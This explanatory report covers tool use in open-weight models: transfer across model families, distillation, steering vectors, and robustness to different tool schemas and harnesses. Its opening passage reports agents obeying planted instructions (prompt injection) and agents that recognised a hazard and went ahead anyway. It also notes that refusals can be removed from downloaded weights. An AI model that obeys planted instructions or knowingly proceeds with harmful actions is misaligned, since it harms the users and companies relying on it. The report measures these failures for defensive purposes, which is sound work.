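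Whoever runs an open-weight model chooses the safeguards around it. Reflection's policy, a few sentences in the prompt, cut the rate at which Inkling 1T obeyed planted instructions from 43.4% to 1.1%. The policy had little effect on ordinary work, where gpt-oss-120b's score fell by about one point. But on a second set of tasks, gpt-oss-120b still obeyed 11.6% of planted instructions with the policy in place. Chen and colleagues also found that defences in the prompt had limited effect against sophisticated attacks, and they recommend adding controls outside the model. For example, a harness could require a person's approval before every payment.

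With defences in place, even a weak open-weight model can come close to proprietary ones. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreates security incidents involving agents and tests five models on them. With added defences, DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in 6% of sessions, compared with 7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 4% for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 1% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

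All five models caused more harm in incidents with no attacker than in those with planted instructions. In 22 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 49 harmful sessions, the agent recognised the hazard and went ahead anyway. A company that defends only against planted instructions would miss many harmful incidents.

Open weights let whoever runs a model change its safeguards, which can help against planted instructions but makes harmful requests harder to block. A company that doesn't want strangers to hijack its agent can add as many defences as it likes. But someone who wants help with a harmful request can run the model without filters and, as CAISI points out, remove the refusals from the model itself. A proprietary provider can keep its filters on and close a customer's account, but Moonshot AI can't do either once someone has downloaded Kimi K3.

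## Does tool-use training carry over from one model family to another?

Researchers usually test a training recipe on only one or two model families. In the few small studies that tried the same data or method on several families, all of them improved, though not equally. Models can also learn from transcripts generated by a model from another family. The mechanism that determines whether a model calls a tool seems similar across families, although nobody has moved it from one model to another.

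### The same data on different base models

In *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) trained four Qwen2.5 models and two DeepSeek-Coder models on the same 15,790 examples, whereas Laskar and colleagues used only Qwen3 models. The dataset covers real web services from 40 countries and requests in 29 languages. For example, a Japanese tourist planning a trip to Lijiang might ask in Japanese for information from a Chinese weather service.

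Zhang and Zhu tested the models on 1,750 other requests, many of which needed services absent from the training data. The table gives one F1 score for the choice of tools and another that also covers argument names and values.

| Model | Tools: before → after | Tools and arguments: before → after | Correct format after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 53.2 → 97.8 | 42.7 → 90.3 | 99.8% |
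| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 67.2 → 97.7 | 53.8 → 90.2 | 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 47.5 → 97.5 | 41.3 → 89.4 | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 48.8 → 97.6 | 38.4 → 90.0 | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B-v1.5 | 25.3 → 76.5 | 19.6 → 68.0 | 78.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 3.3 → 56.4 | 2.2 → 45.9 | 79.3% |

All six models improved by at least 30 points on both scores. The DeepSeek models gained about as much as the Qwen models, but they started much lower and finished well behind. The four Qwen models ended within a point of each other, even though their starting scores for choosing tools differed by almost 20 points.

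Zhang and Zhu attribute DeepSeek-Coder's lower scores to its limited multilingual ability and weaker instruction-following. Even after training, more than a fifth of its answers did not follow the required format. DeepSeek-Coder is also a generation older than Qwen2.5, so the gap may be due more to age than to family, and the result is a poor guide to DeepSeek's current models.

Zhang and Zhu tested only the Qwen models on outside benchmarks, where all four improved. Such tests can uncover side effects. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, one mix of training data gave a small model near-perfect scores on tasks like those in training, but cut its accuracy on BFCL's non-live part from 88.0% to 31.4%. Stock refusals in the public part of the data had taught the model not to call tools. Filtering them out raised its accuracy to 84.8%.

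The same paper compares three families trained on identical data, which came mostly from a simulated office with tools for email, calendars and tasks. The models were Qwen3-1.7B, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Falcon3-3B, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. They completed 4% to 25% of the office tasks before training and 69% to 99% afterwards. They also gained 26 to 55 points on harder office tasks and on tasks in an online shop that was absent from the training data. On BFCL, though, the effect of training differed by family. When using unfamiliar tools, all three also had trouble applying the habit of asking the user before doing something irreversible.

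*GenesisFunc* (2026) reports gains on both the live and non-live parts of BFCL after training Qwen3-14B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same generated dataset. Models that started with lower scores tended to improve more in relative terms, partly because a model that already scores 90% can gain at most 10 points.

### The same method, with each model making its own data

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same training method across model families but does not share training data between them. The method starts with two copies of the same model. One copy, the Generator, generates a user's request, a list of tools and the correct call. The other, the Solver, attempts the task eight times. The Generator earns the full reward for difficulty when the Solver succeeds in two to six of the eight attempts, because such a task is neither trivial nor impossible.

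The Generator then writes 10,000 tasks. Software removes duplicates and unreliable answers, and the Solver trains on 2,000 of the remaining tasks using GRPO. The cycle runs three times. Here are the accuracies of two models of similar size on five tool-calling benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| ToolAlpaca | 45.6% → 53.5% | 36.0% → 43.9% |
| Seal-Tools | 69.7% → 78.2% | 68.7% → 77.2% |
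| NexusRaven | 44.3% → 47.8% | 45.6% → 46.9% |
| API-Bank | 45.0% → 47.9% | 27.1% → 30.2% |
| SNIPS | 14.3% → 15.6% | 12.3% → 14.4% |
| **Reported average gain** | **4.5 points** | **4.4 points** |

(The five rows actually average 4.8 and 4.6 points, so the reported averages contain a small error, but the two gains are nearly equal either way.)

Size made a much bigger difference than family. The same method raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's average by more than 22 points and Qwen2.5-0.5B's by about 15. In longer runs, the smaller models stopped improving after about three rounds while the 3-billion-parameter model kept improving, so results after three rounds may understate what the larger models can gain. The study included only one Llama model, too few to tell whether size matters as much in that family.

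All four of these comparisons include Qwen, and none includes a model with more than 14 billion parameters. These results give developers good reason to try a public dataset on a small model from another family, but not to expect the same final score. Prompt changes can transfer even less well, as AgentFloor's model-specific fixes showed.

### Learning from another family's transcripts

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers in Zhang and Zhu's dataset, so the Qwen and DeepSeek models were already learning from other families. This works because transcripts are text, so a developer can take a call that Kimi K2 wrote with its own special tokens, rewrite it with Qwen's tags, and use it to train a Qwen model. Scoring the student token by token, as IQuest-Q1's developers did, is harder between families because the teacher and student may split the same text into different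 tokens.

According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026), developers can filter, rebalance and reuse a teacher model's transcripts long after the teacher has finished. But the student model learns only from situations the teacher reached. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never made, the transcripts may contain no example of how to recover.

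Inkling, a Thinking Machines model with 975 billion parameters (41 billion active), began its tool-use training this way. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) covered the release on 15 July. Thinking Machines says in its launch post that it trained Inkling from scratch, then began post-training with a round of SFT on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5. That round used a small fraction of the post-training compute. Most of the rest went to RL, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

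Inkling later beat Kimi K2.5 on several agent benchmarks in Thinking Machines' comparison. It scored 74.1% on MCP-Atlas, compared with 64.0% for Kimi K2.5, and 23.7% on τ³-Banking, compared with 14.2%. A model can therefore outperform one of the models that generated its training examples, at least after a great deal of RL. Thinking Machines doesn't report how Inkling would have done without those examples. They probably mattered most at the start, because a model that never writes a valid call gets no reward to learn from.

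### Which teacher works best?

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, ran a controlled test of learning from other model families. Four teacher models solved the same tasks by typing commands in the same harness. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B separately on about 8,100 successful transcripts from each teacher, then tested the trained models on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

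| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Actions preceded by a relevant check | Qwen3-8B after training | Qwen3-32B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 2.5% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 7.3% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 13.4% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Qwen3-32B scored only about 3.5% before training, so transcripts from every family helped it. A teacher from the students' own family had no advantage. The strongest agent, Claude Opus 4.6, was the worst teacher, and the weakest, DeepSeek-V3.2, was the best, although its lead over GLM-5 is small enough to be due to chance.

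Yang and colleagues think the good teachers showed more of their checking. They measure this with a ratio:

targeted observation ratio = actions preceded by a check of the relevant file or folder / all actions

An agent raises the ratio when it reads a settings file before editing it, and lowers the ratio when it edits without reading first. Claude Opus 4.6 could often make the right change without reading first, but a weaker student model that copies this habit will be guessing.

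To test the explanation, they retrained Qwen3-32B on DeepSeek-V3.2's transcripts but left some turns out of the training signal. Its score fell from 20.6% to 17.2% when they left out turns with relevant checks, but only to 19.1% when they left out the same number of random turns. Checking therefore seems to matter, but it may not account for the whole difference between teachers. Claude's transcripts were also the shortest, averaging 3.8 turns, so its students had fewer steps to learn from. Length alone doesn't explain the ranking, because GLM-5's transcripts were shorter than Qwen3.5-Plus's, yet the larger student did better when trained on them.

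Even failed attempts were useful. Qwen3-32B reached 16.1% after training on 2,500 transcripts in which DeepSeek-V3.2 didn't solve the task, about the same as after training on 8,100 of Claude's successes. The smaller student did much worse when trained on the failures, scoring 3.5%.

Student models also pick up a teacher's patterns of tool use. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) examines SWE-agent-LM-32B, a Qwen-based model trained on transcripts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student learned all the types of action its teacher used, but its choices among them were less varied. Copying the teacher more closely had little to do with success. Successful runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns, and failed runs 19.3%.

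### Further training of the same weights

Two other models, Composer 2 and Tenet, are based much more directly on Kimi than Inkling is. Their developers continued training Kimi's weights, so the ability to call tools did not have to transfer to a different model family.

| Model | Starting weights | What Kimi contributed | Main further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | New | Some of the first SFT examples | RL on many kinds of task |
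| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | The whole starting model | More pretraining on code, then RL |
| Tenet | Kimi K3 | The whole starting model | RL on legal tasks |

Cursor, which makes a code editor, chose Kimi K2.5 after testing possible base models on its own code and on coding knowledge, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It trained the model further on mostly code, then ran RL in the harness its customers use. Moonshot AI confirmed that Kimi K2.5 was the foundation in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

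A good starting model can still lose useful behaviours during RL. Composer 2, for example, sometimes stopped using its other tools and did everything through the terminal. Cursor watched for such changes and added rewards to correct them when necessary.

Cursor also tried part of its recipe on another family. It gave three copies of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B different amounts of extra pretraining, then put each through a little SFT and an identical RL run. The versions that had become better at predicting Cursor's code earned higher rewards in RL. This result supports using the method on more than one family, but the experiment did not transfer any of Kimi K2.5's skills to Qwen.

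The company Harvey trained Tenet, a model for legal work, from Kimi K3. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes about 1,750 practice environments, each with a request from a law firm partner, a client's documents and a detailed grading rubric. Harvey used LoRA, which adds a small set of weights to a model. These weights fit only models with the same internal dimensions, so they cannot be attached unchanged to a Qwen model.

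On unseen tasks from Harvey's main benchmark, the share on which the model met every criterion rose by 9 percentage points, to almost twice Kimi K3's level. On contract tasks it rose by 2 points, or about one task, since that test has only 50.

Tenet also beat Kimi K3 on other companies' legal agent benchmarks that weren't used in its training. Harvey's harness may account for much of the gain on one of them, APEX Agents, because running the original Kimi K3 in that harness raised its score from the published 58.8% to 67.5%.

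Starting from a model that already calls tools well is an obvious choice for a company that wants a specialised agent. But Composer 2 and Tenet don't show whether the same training would have worked as well on GLM or DeepSeek. Harvey also trained GLM-5.2 and a Qwen3.8 model, but for different jobs.

### Do different families decide to call a tool in the same way?

Models could produce similar behaviour through very different internal processes. Gong and colleagues looked for a shared process using their pairs of "write" and "discuss" prompts, starting with Qwen3-8B without its reasoning step.

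For 300 pairs, they recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at one layer and at the last position before the reply. They then averaged the difference:

tool-call vector = average of (numbers after "write" − numbers after "discuss")

The real lists have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two. In one pair, "write" gives (5, 1) and "discuss" gives (2, 3), a difference of (3, −2). In another pair, the difference is (5, 0). The average of the two differences is (4, −1). If a new "discuss" prompt gives (2, 2), adding this average vector changes it to (6, 1), which looks much more like a "write" prompt.

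On 200 new pairs, adding the vector raised the share of "discuss" prompts that led to a tool call from 0% to 100%. Subtracting it lowered the share for "write" prompts from 100% to 0%. The results are this clean partly because Gong and colleagues had kept only pairs in which changing the verb changed the decision.

They therefore tried the same vector in τ²-bench conversations, which have 16 or more tools and a long history of messages and calls. Subtracting it stopped 36.7% of the calls that Qwen3-8B would have made. Adding it produced a call on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have written text. The effect was less complete than in the simple prompts but still real, since a random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

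The vector seems to work mainly by removing suppression of tool calls. Qwen3-8B tended to call a tool by default when a prompt contained a task and instructions for writing tool calls. The average probability of a call was 85% with a neutral verb such as "handle", but 0.4% with verbs like "discuss". Gong and colleagues traced this drop to signals that suppress the default, and found that "write" mostly doesn't suppress it.

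They repeated the analysis on six more models, calculating a new vector for each. The table shows how often the vector changed a model's decision in τ²-bench, and how often subtracting it stopped tool calls after indirect requests, such as "I haven't gotten to this yet".

| Model | τ²-bench: calls stopped by subtracting | τ²-bench: calls started by adding | Indirect requests: calls stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
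| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 83.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 70.0% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 73.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4% | 7.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% | 69.0% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 75.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 95.5% | 45.0% | 35.5% |

A vector of this kind worked in all three families, even though each marks the start of a tool call differently. In every model, the signals that suppress a call contributed more to the vector than those that promote one. The strength of the effect varied widely, as much within the Qwen family as between families. Adding the vector started calls on 83.0% of Qwen3-4B's text turns but only 7.5% of Qwen3.5-4B's.

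The figures for different families aren't strictly comparable, because the Qwen models handled telecom conversations while Mistral and Granite handled retail ones. Gong and colleagues also calculated the vectors for Mistral and Qwen3.5-4B from τ²-bench conversations rather than coding tasks. Five of the seven models are Qwen models, and the largest has 24 billion parameters, so the mechanism may differ in Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

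The study covers only the decision to call a tool, not whether the model picks the right one or fills in its arguments correctly. The similarity may also arise simply because these models all learned to begin a call with a special marker, and training on similar tasks could lead each to a similar solution independently.

Gong and colleagues never put one model's vector into another. Models of different sizes may have vectors of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the same position can mean different things. Someone who wanted Granite to call tools more often couldn't use Qwen3-8B's vector, but could calculate one for Granite with the same method.

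## Does it carry over to unfamiliar tool definitions and agent harnesses?

Two developers can describe the same tools in very different ways. One might define a single function for a thermostat and the other five, and their naming styles might differ too. A model that has learned to use tools in general should handle both versions, but in tests many open-weight models don't. Training on more varied tools helps mainly with the kinds of variation it includes. Moving a model to a new agent harness can hardly hurt its performance or ruin it, depending largely on how the model was trained.

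### The same action in ten forms

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, rewrote a set of tools in many equivalent ways and measured how much each change affected models' success. One of their tools sets a home's thermostat. Suppose a user wants the upstairs heated to 21 degrees. In shorthand, here are ten ways to make that request:

```
Original
  set_thermostat(zone="upstairs", mode="heat", temperature=21)

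Merged, flat: one tool for all 13 climate functions
  execute(operation="set_thermostat", set_thermostat::zone="upstairs",
          set_thermostat::mode="heat", set_thermostat::temperature=21)

Merged, nested
  execute(operation="set_thermostat",
          arguments={zone: "upstairs", mode: "heat", temperature: 21})

Merged, union
  execute(set_thermostat={zone: "upstairs", mode: "heat", temperature: 21})

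Split: the mode becomes part of the name
  set_thermostat_mode_heat(zone="upstairs", temperature=21)

Nested arguments
  set_thermostat(options={zone: "upstairs", mode: "heat", temperature: 21})

Opaque name
  fn_1748c5(zone="upstairs", mode="heat", temperature=21)

Transaction: five calls
  begin_set_thermostat()                      returns an ID, say "t1"
  set_set_thermostat_zone(txn_id="t1", zone="upstairs")
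  set_set_thermostat_mode(txn_id="t1", mode="heat")
  set_set_thermostat_temperature(txn_id="t1", temperature=21)
  commit_set_thermostat(txn_id="t1")

Reference: two calls
  resolve_set_thermostat__zone(query="upstairs")   returns a code, say "z1"
  set_thermostat(zone_ref="z1", mode="heat", temperature=21)

Discovery: two calls
  list_methods(class="climate")               returns names and arguments
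  invoke(class="climate", method="set_thermostat",
         arguments={zone: "upstairs", mode: "heat", temperature: 21})
```

A program translates each version back into the original action and runs it, so every version can do the same things. If a call doesn't fit the current version, the program returns an error and the model can try again. The model passes only if the actions it carries out exactly match the expected ones.

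The test has 2,748 requests, covering 168 functions in 12 invented settings such as a car, a calendar and a robot vacuum. With the original tools, 585 requests need one call, 1,747 need several independent calls, and 416 need a sequence in which later calls depend on earlier ones. Nine open-weight models with 4 to 35 billion parameters attempted every request with the original tools and 31 rewritten versions. Two more models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, attempted them through their developers' services with 13 of the versions. Liu and colleagues call both models closed, but Z.ai has released the weights of GLM-5.3, so GLM-5.3-Flash may be open-weight too.

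### Which changes matter

Success ranged from zero to 97%, depending on the model and the version of the tools. Merging all of a setting's functions into one tool did much more harm than splitting them, even when splitting produced about ten times as many functions. Liu and colleagues report a median loss of 19 points for the flat merge across the nine models, but the median from the figures in their appendix is 17. The table shows how the three styles of merging changed some models' scores.

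| Model | Original tools | Flat | Nested | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | −41 | −45 | −74 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77% | −70 | −73 | −74 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% | −1 | −33 | −22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | −5 | −28 | −24 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79% | −79 | −55 | −3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | −1 | −64 | −2 |

No style works reliably with every model. Gemma-4-12B failed every request with the flat version but did almost as well as usual with the union version. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the most robust models, lost 64 points when the arguments moved into a nested object.

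Many of these failures were mistakes of form. With the flat version, a model often chose the right action but called `set_thermostat` directly, although its only tool was `execute`. When Liu and colleagues ran such calls instead of rejecting them, Qwen3-30B-A3B's score rose by 69 points, almost back to its usual level. Using constrained decoding to force just the first call to use a real tool raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score from 7% to 74% and Gemma-4-12B's from zero to 50%, but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's by 12 points.

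Developers who need to merge tools may get better results by grouping related functions. With the 168 functions merged into 12 tools, Qwen3-4B scored 66% when each tool covered one setting and 23% when the groups were random. Giving the tools meaningful names instead of labels like "group_01" made almost no difference to its score.

Smaller changes had little effect on most models. Nesting one tool's arguments, reordering them or removing the descriptions never changed a model's score by more than 4 points. Opaque names halved the score of Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but lowered the others' scores by at most 3 points, because they could still read the descriptions.

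Spreading one action over several calls was hardest for most of the older models. Qwen3-4B fell from 77% to 28% with transactions and to 7% with discovery, whereas the two Qwen3.5 models scored 75% to 84% on such tasks. The scores of GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash also varied by 32 points between versions, but these two models did worst when they saw the functions from all 12 settings at once.

Liu and colleagues then rewrote the tools of four established benchmarks, including BFCL and MCP-Atlas. The flat merge lowered Qwen3.5-27B's BFCL score from 73% to 6%, but had lowered its score on the invented tasks by only one point. One likely reason is that the BFCL test dropped invalid calls without an error message, so the model couldn't correct itself. Removing descriptions also lowered its score by 23 points on BFCL, where the tools depend more on them.

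These problems are hard to predict without trying real tasks. Qwen3-4B followed the transaction steps on 97% of simple instructions but completed only 28% of the requests that used them. Qwen2.5-32B failed nearly all the simple instructions but completed 77% of the requests. Running a model on about 100 real requests per version ranked the versions almost as well as the full test, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means the same order. A developer can use this smaller test to choose between two sets of tool definitions.

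### Can training make a model more flexible?

Liu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B on 2,000 requests from eight of the settings. They used either the original tools alone or a mixture of seven versions that included the flat merge, transactions and discovery. The table shows the change in points.

| Tools in the test | Untrained | SFT, original tools | SFT, mixture | RL, original tools | RL, mixture |
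|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | +2 | −8 | +5 | +4 |
| Merged, flat | 36% | +11 | +34 | +11 | +43 |
| One merged tool per setting | 66% | −26 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| Descriptions removed | 78% | 0 | −10 | +4 | +3 |
| Transaction | 28% | −10 | +23 | +2 | +34 |
| Discovery | 7% | −5 | +67 | +6 | +68 |

Further training on the original tools barely helped with the hard versions, but training on the mixture did help. RL achieved this without the losses that SFT caused elsewhere.

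The comparison is a little unfair to SFT, whose results varied greatly between runs. With the original tools, four runs on the same mixture scored from 42% to 84%. The training requests were also stiffly worded. In a separate experiment, rewriting 2,000 of them in everyday language raised the average SFT score from 47% to 70%. RL did better with the same stiffly worded requests.

Training helped less with changes the model had not seen. After SFT on seven kinds of change, a model improved by 14.6 points on those changes and by 8.8 on new combinations of them, but lost 2.4 points on new kinds of splitting and merging. On the established benchmarks, RL on the mixture added an average of 3 points for changes in the mixture and 0.3 for other changes.

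Liu and colleagues conclude that training fixes a model's failures on a version only when that version is in the training data, but some of their runs don't fit this rule. SFT on transactions alone raised Qwen3-4B's score with the flat merge from 37% to 75%. One RL run on transactions alone raised its discovery score from 7% to 49%, but the score reached only 8% when the software ran invalid calls instead of rejecting them. A model may learn to read the schema more carefully when its calls are rejected, which would help with other unfamiliar tools too.

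Sometimes a developer can skip the training and add an explanation to the prompt instead. One sentence on how to use the merged tool added 28 points, and a similar sentence for discovery added 45, but the explanation for transactions added only 6.

### Renaming tools to suit the model

Another option is to change the tools instead of the model. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that small models often invent a plausible tool name instead of using the one provided. Its method, PA-Tool, finds the name that a model would naturally give each tool.

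The model reads a tool's description and proposes a name 32 times. PA-Tool then counts how many of the other proposals are close to each name and picks the name with the most neighbours. "Close" means that the number of single-character edits between two names is at most

0.2 × length of the longest proposal

Suppose there were only four proposals: `get_weather`, `getWeather`, `get_weather_now` and `check_weather_report`. The longest has 20 characters, so names count as neighbours if they are within four edits of each other. `get_weather` has two neighbours, because it is two edits from `getWeather` and four from `get_weather_now`. Those two names have one neighbour each and `check_weather_report` has none, so PA-Tool picks `get_weather`. The software keeps a list of old and new names to translate the model's calls.

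On RoTBench, a benchmark with 568 tools, four small models picked the right tool 5.7 to 10.5 percentage points more often with the new names. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most, going from 58.1% to 68.6%, and on another benchmark it invented tool names 80% less often. Gains on whole customer service tasks were smaller. Llama-3.1-8B completed 11.1% of them with the new names and 9.7% with the old ones.

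Tool names chosen by one model family can help another. Llama-3.1-8B did 8.1 points better on one test with names from Qwen2.5-7B than with the originals. Three annotators found the new names easier to understand in 52% of comparisons and preferred the originals in 10%. The originals included brand names such as "Figlet", which became `ascii_converter`, so the improvement should be smaller for tools that already have clear names.

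Renaming also helped a fine-tuned model. Supervised fine-tuning on examples from another benchmark raised Llama-3.1-8B's RoTBench score to 61.0%, and adding new names raised it to 65.7%, still below the 68.6% it reached with new names and no training.

These gains seem to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that even meaningless names lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by at most 3 points. In their tests, the model could see an error and try again, which may have hidden some naming mistakes.

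### How a model overfits to its harness

Besides supplying the tools, a harness can control what the model sees of its earlier work and when it plans or stops. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes three ways in which a model trained in only one harness can come to depend on it:

- **Format:** the model learns one way of writing tool calls and makes more errors when the notation changes.
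- **Context:** the model expects its history in a certain order and does worse when a harness rearranges it.
- **Control flow:** the model relies on the harness to tell it when to reflect or stop, and plans badly without those prompts.

KAT-Coder-V2.5 is a coding model that the Chinese video company Kuaishou offers through a hosted service. To prevent overfitting to any one harness, the team used many during reinforcement learning. The simple mini-swe-agent leaves the model's history intact, while others, such as Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and OpenHands, can shorten or reorganise it during a long task. The team also randomly changed tool names, argument styles and output formats, and added faults such as missing software and cut-off results.

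Training across harnesses causes a tokenization problem. A harness normally exchanges text with the model, and the server converts that text back into tokens before each turn. The new tokens may differ from the ones the model wrote, so training could reward or penalise tokens the model never chose. The team found such differences in about 40% of attempts with around 200 turns, and fixed the problem by sending tokens directly to the model's server.

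The approach is sensible, but the report's results don't show how well the model would do in a harness it had never used. The main comparison with other models used Claude Code, one of the harnesses in training. KAT-Coder-V2.5 scored 65.2% on SWE-Bench Pro there, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 69.2%.

### When training makes a model less adaptable

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of overfitting directly in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*. They used RL to train Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B in a text simulation of household tasks, such as cleaning a knife and putting it in a drawer.

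The study used three harnesses. The basic one gave a short description of each tool, and the middle one also listed the tools that would work at each step. The richest one added detailed descriptions and a reminder of what the agent was carrying.

During training, every model had 13 tools with names like `Go`. For the hardest test, the researchers renamed the tools and grouped them into five, so `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. They kept each model's harness and updated the descriptions to match. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B trained with GiGPO, a version of GRPO that also compares individual steps.

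| Harness | Drop in success with the new tools | Calls in an invalid format |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 47.8 points | 81.2% |
| Middle | 45.2 points | 75.1% |
| Richest | 17.3 points | 4.3% |

Models trained in the two simpler harnesses made up calls such as `GoTo("countertop 1")`, which fitted neither the old tools nor the new ones. After training with ordinary GRPO in the basic harness, Qwen2.5-7B completed 2.7% of tasks with the new tools, down from 13.5% before training. The models adapted much better when the researchers only renamed the tools and kept all 13, which matches Liu and colleagues' finding that regrouping tools does more harm than renaming them.

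Giving a model a better harness only after training recovered little of the benefit. Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO, scored 22.5 points lower when it used the richest harness only at test time than when it had also trained with it. For Qwen2.5-3B with GiGPO, extra training equal to one fifth of the normal budget raised the score from 67.6% to 75.9%, still about six points below the result of using the richest harness throughout.

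The rich harnesses listed exactly which tools would succeed at each step, which the simulation could work out but real harnesses may not be able to. That list can't explain the whole effect, since the middle harness had it too and its model still failed. The detailed descriptions probably made reading them useful during training. A model that sees the same 13 tools thousands of times can succeed by memorising their names.

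### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in six harnesses

Large models with broader training can be much more adaptable. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports the model's scores on DeepSWE (programming) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) in eight configurations of six harnesses, with the same weights and tasks each time. The last column shows whether DeepSeek lists the harness among those it used in RL.

| Harness | Tools | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Named in RL |
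|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | One, for typing commands | 74.2% | 90.3% | No |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | One, for typing commands | 72.6% | 90.6% | Yes |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 26 | 70.5% | 85.8% | Yes |
| Claude Code | Its usual tools | 69.8% | 88.0% | Yes |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | One that runs programs, which can use 24 others | 67.6% | 85.8% | Yes |
| Pi | Files, commands and search | 66.2% | 86.1% | Yes |
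| Codex | Adapted versions of its tools | 65.6% | 84.1% | No |
| OpenCode | Files, commands and delegation | 65.5% | 85.0% | Yes |

The model's score doesn't drop sharply in any harness, and training in a harness doesn't obviously explain its score there. It scored highest on DeepSWE in mini-SWE, which DeepSeek doesn't name as a training harness, and lowest in OpenCode, which DeepSeek does name. Both configurations with a single command-line tool beat all the others on both tests. The model was probably trained on so many ordinary commands that such a tool is hardly unfamiliar. Four versions of Claude Code gave nearly identical results, between 68.4% and 69.8% on DeepSWE.

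The remaining differences still matter when comparing models. DeepSeek reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 74.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0%. That score comes from mini-SWE, which the benchmark's official setup specifies. In every other configuration, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored below 73.0%, although the other two models might also score differently in those configurations.

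DeepSeek credits the variety of environments, tool schemas and interaction formats in its training data. To produce this variety, it had AI agents turn real coding sessions and public software projects into tasks. One agent checked that the project would run and designed the task, and another built the environment and removed traces of the solution. Several other agents attempted the task, an inspector agent looked for errors and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixed them.

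During RL, each harness ran in its own sandbox, and a separate program converted its records into a common format for training. DeepSeek also merged the weights of models trained in different harnesses and started further runs from the merged model. But it didn't train a comparison model in only one harness, so the report doesn't show how much of the adaptability came from training in several.

### Why do the results differ so much?

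DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost at most 8.7 points between harnesses, while Kim and colleagues' models lost up to 48 points when their tools changed. DeepSeek's model has 552 billion parameters and was trained on a wide range of tasks, whereas Kim and colleagues' models had at most 7 billion and were trained on only six types of household task with one set of tools.

The tests also changed different things. Most coding harnesses let a model read files, edit them and run commands, so much of the work stays familiar when a model moves between them, whereas regrouping 13 household tools into five changes the form of every call. The harness tests of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did not include merged tools or transactions, and a fairer test would.

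Liu and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that variety itself helps, because they trained the same model on the same requests with and without it. But most of the benefit was limited to changes like those in training. DeepSeek's and Kuaishou's models may be adaptable partly because they were trained in harnesses very similar to the ones their customers use.

Better results in a new harness don't necessarily mean that a skill has carried over. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Orchard*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking as a personal assistant on about 200 invented tasks. It succeeded at least once in three attempts on 59.6% of benchmark tasks. In ZeroClaw, which the researchers describe as a stronger harness, that share rose to 73.9%, and the share it completed in all three attempts rose from 31.7% to 41.0%. ZeroClaw might have helped the model just as much without this training.

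### Changing the harness to suit the model

A developer who can't retrain a model can still improve its harness. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) automated this in *HARNESS²* for Google's proprietary Gemini 3.5 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5, without changing either model's weights. By default, a third model, Claude Opus 4.8, edited the harness.

The model first attempts each task in the standard harness. The editor studies the attempt and writes two new versions of the harness, one that fixes general problems, such as poor planning, and one that adds knowledge about the subject. The model tries the task in both, and the editor combines the changes that seem to have helped into a final version. The editor also saves useful lessons for later tasks, and lessons from one benchmark improved results on another.

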